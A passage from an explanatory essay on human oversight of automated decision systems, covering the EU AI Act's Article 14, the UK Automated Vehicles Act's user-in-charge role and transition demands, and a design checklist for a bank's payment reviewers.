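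Article 14 covers most of what an operator needs, including knowledge and the power to intervene, but it does not mention how much time she should have. The duty to build in oversight falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, while the deployer, the organisation that uses it, decides how many cases she handles in an hour. Baum and colleagues note that another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary skills and competence. Even so, a provider could supply a well-designed override button to a bank that gives its reviewers three seconds per payment. The requirement that oversight be *effective* would be grounds for objecting to this, though it might be hard to say which company had broken the rule.

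The duty to make operators aware of automation bias has a similar weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers neglects design and context as causes. They also expect the duty to be difficult to enforce. Awareness alone may not help much, since the trained physicians in Pakistan still did worse when ChatGPT gave them flawed recommendations.

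Article 14 goes further for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. Either person can stop a mistaken action by refusing to confirm, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 if they both confirm a false match. However, the second check is much less useful if both people look at the same poor photograph.

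### The UK's "user-in-charge"

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 reduces the operator's duties to match her control. It creates the legal role of "user-in-charge" for someone who sits in a position to drive an authorised self-driving car while the car drives itself. That person generally cannot be prosecuted for offences caused by the car's driving, such as speeding or careless driving. A company authorised under the Act is responsible for that driving. The user-in-charge keeps the duties she can still carry out, such as having insurance.

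The immunity has limits. The car may issue a "transition demand", an instruction to take over within a set period. Once that period ends, she can be liable as a driver again, whether or not she has taken the wheel. The arrangement is therefore fair only if the demand reaches her clearly and leaves enough time for someone who has been reading or talking to understand the road ahead. A demand as late as the alert in Tempe would make her responsible for driving again before she could do it safely.

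The Act would not have protected the Tempe operator, because her job was to supervise a test car that nobody had approved to drive without supervision. It would not protect someone like George McGee either, since a driver who uses an assistance system must keep watching the road. The immunity depends on a clear distinction between supervising a car and riding in it as a passenger. A bank could make the same distinction in a reviewer's contract by stating that she is not responsible for payments the system releases without showing them to her.

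### A short design check

Before approving a design, the bank should be able to do the following.

1. Show that the person and the system together do better than either alone, after paying for the person's time. If they don't, give the person a different task.
2. Compare the operator's expected share with her job description. A reviewer with a share of 2% should not have a contract that makes her responsible for preventing fraud.
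3. Name the evidence she will have that the system lacks.
4. Check that she, her manager and the people who set the alert threshold agree on the cost of each error.
5. Test the design at full speed, with the usual queue, near the end of a shift.
6. For every option on her screen, describe a realistic case in which choosing it would be right and would change the result.
7. Name the person who can change the system's rules, and give that person time to inspect the results and explain them to anyone harmed.
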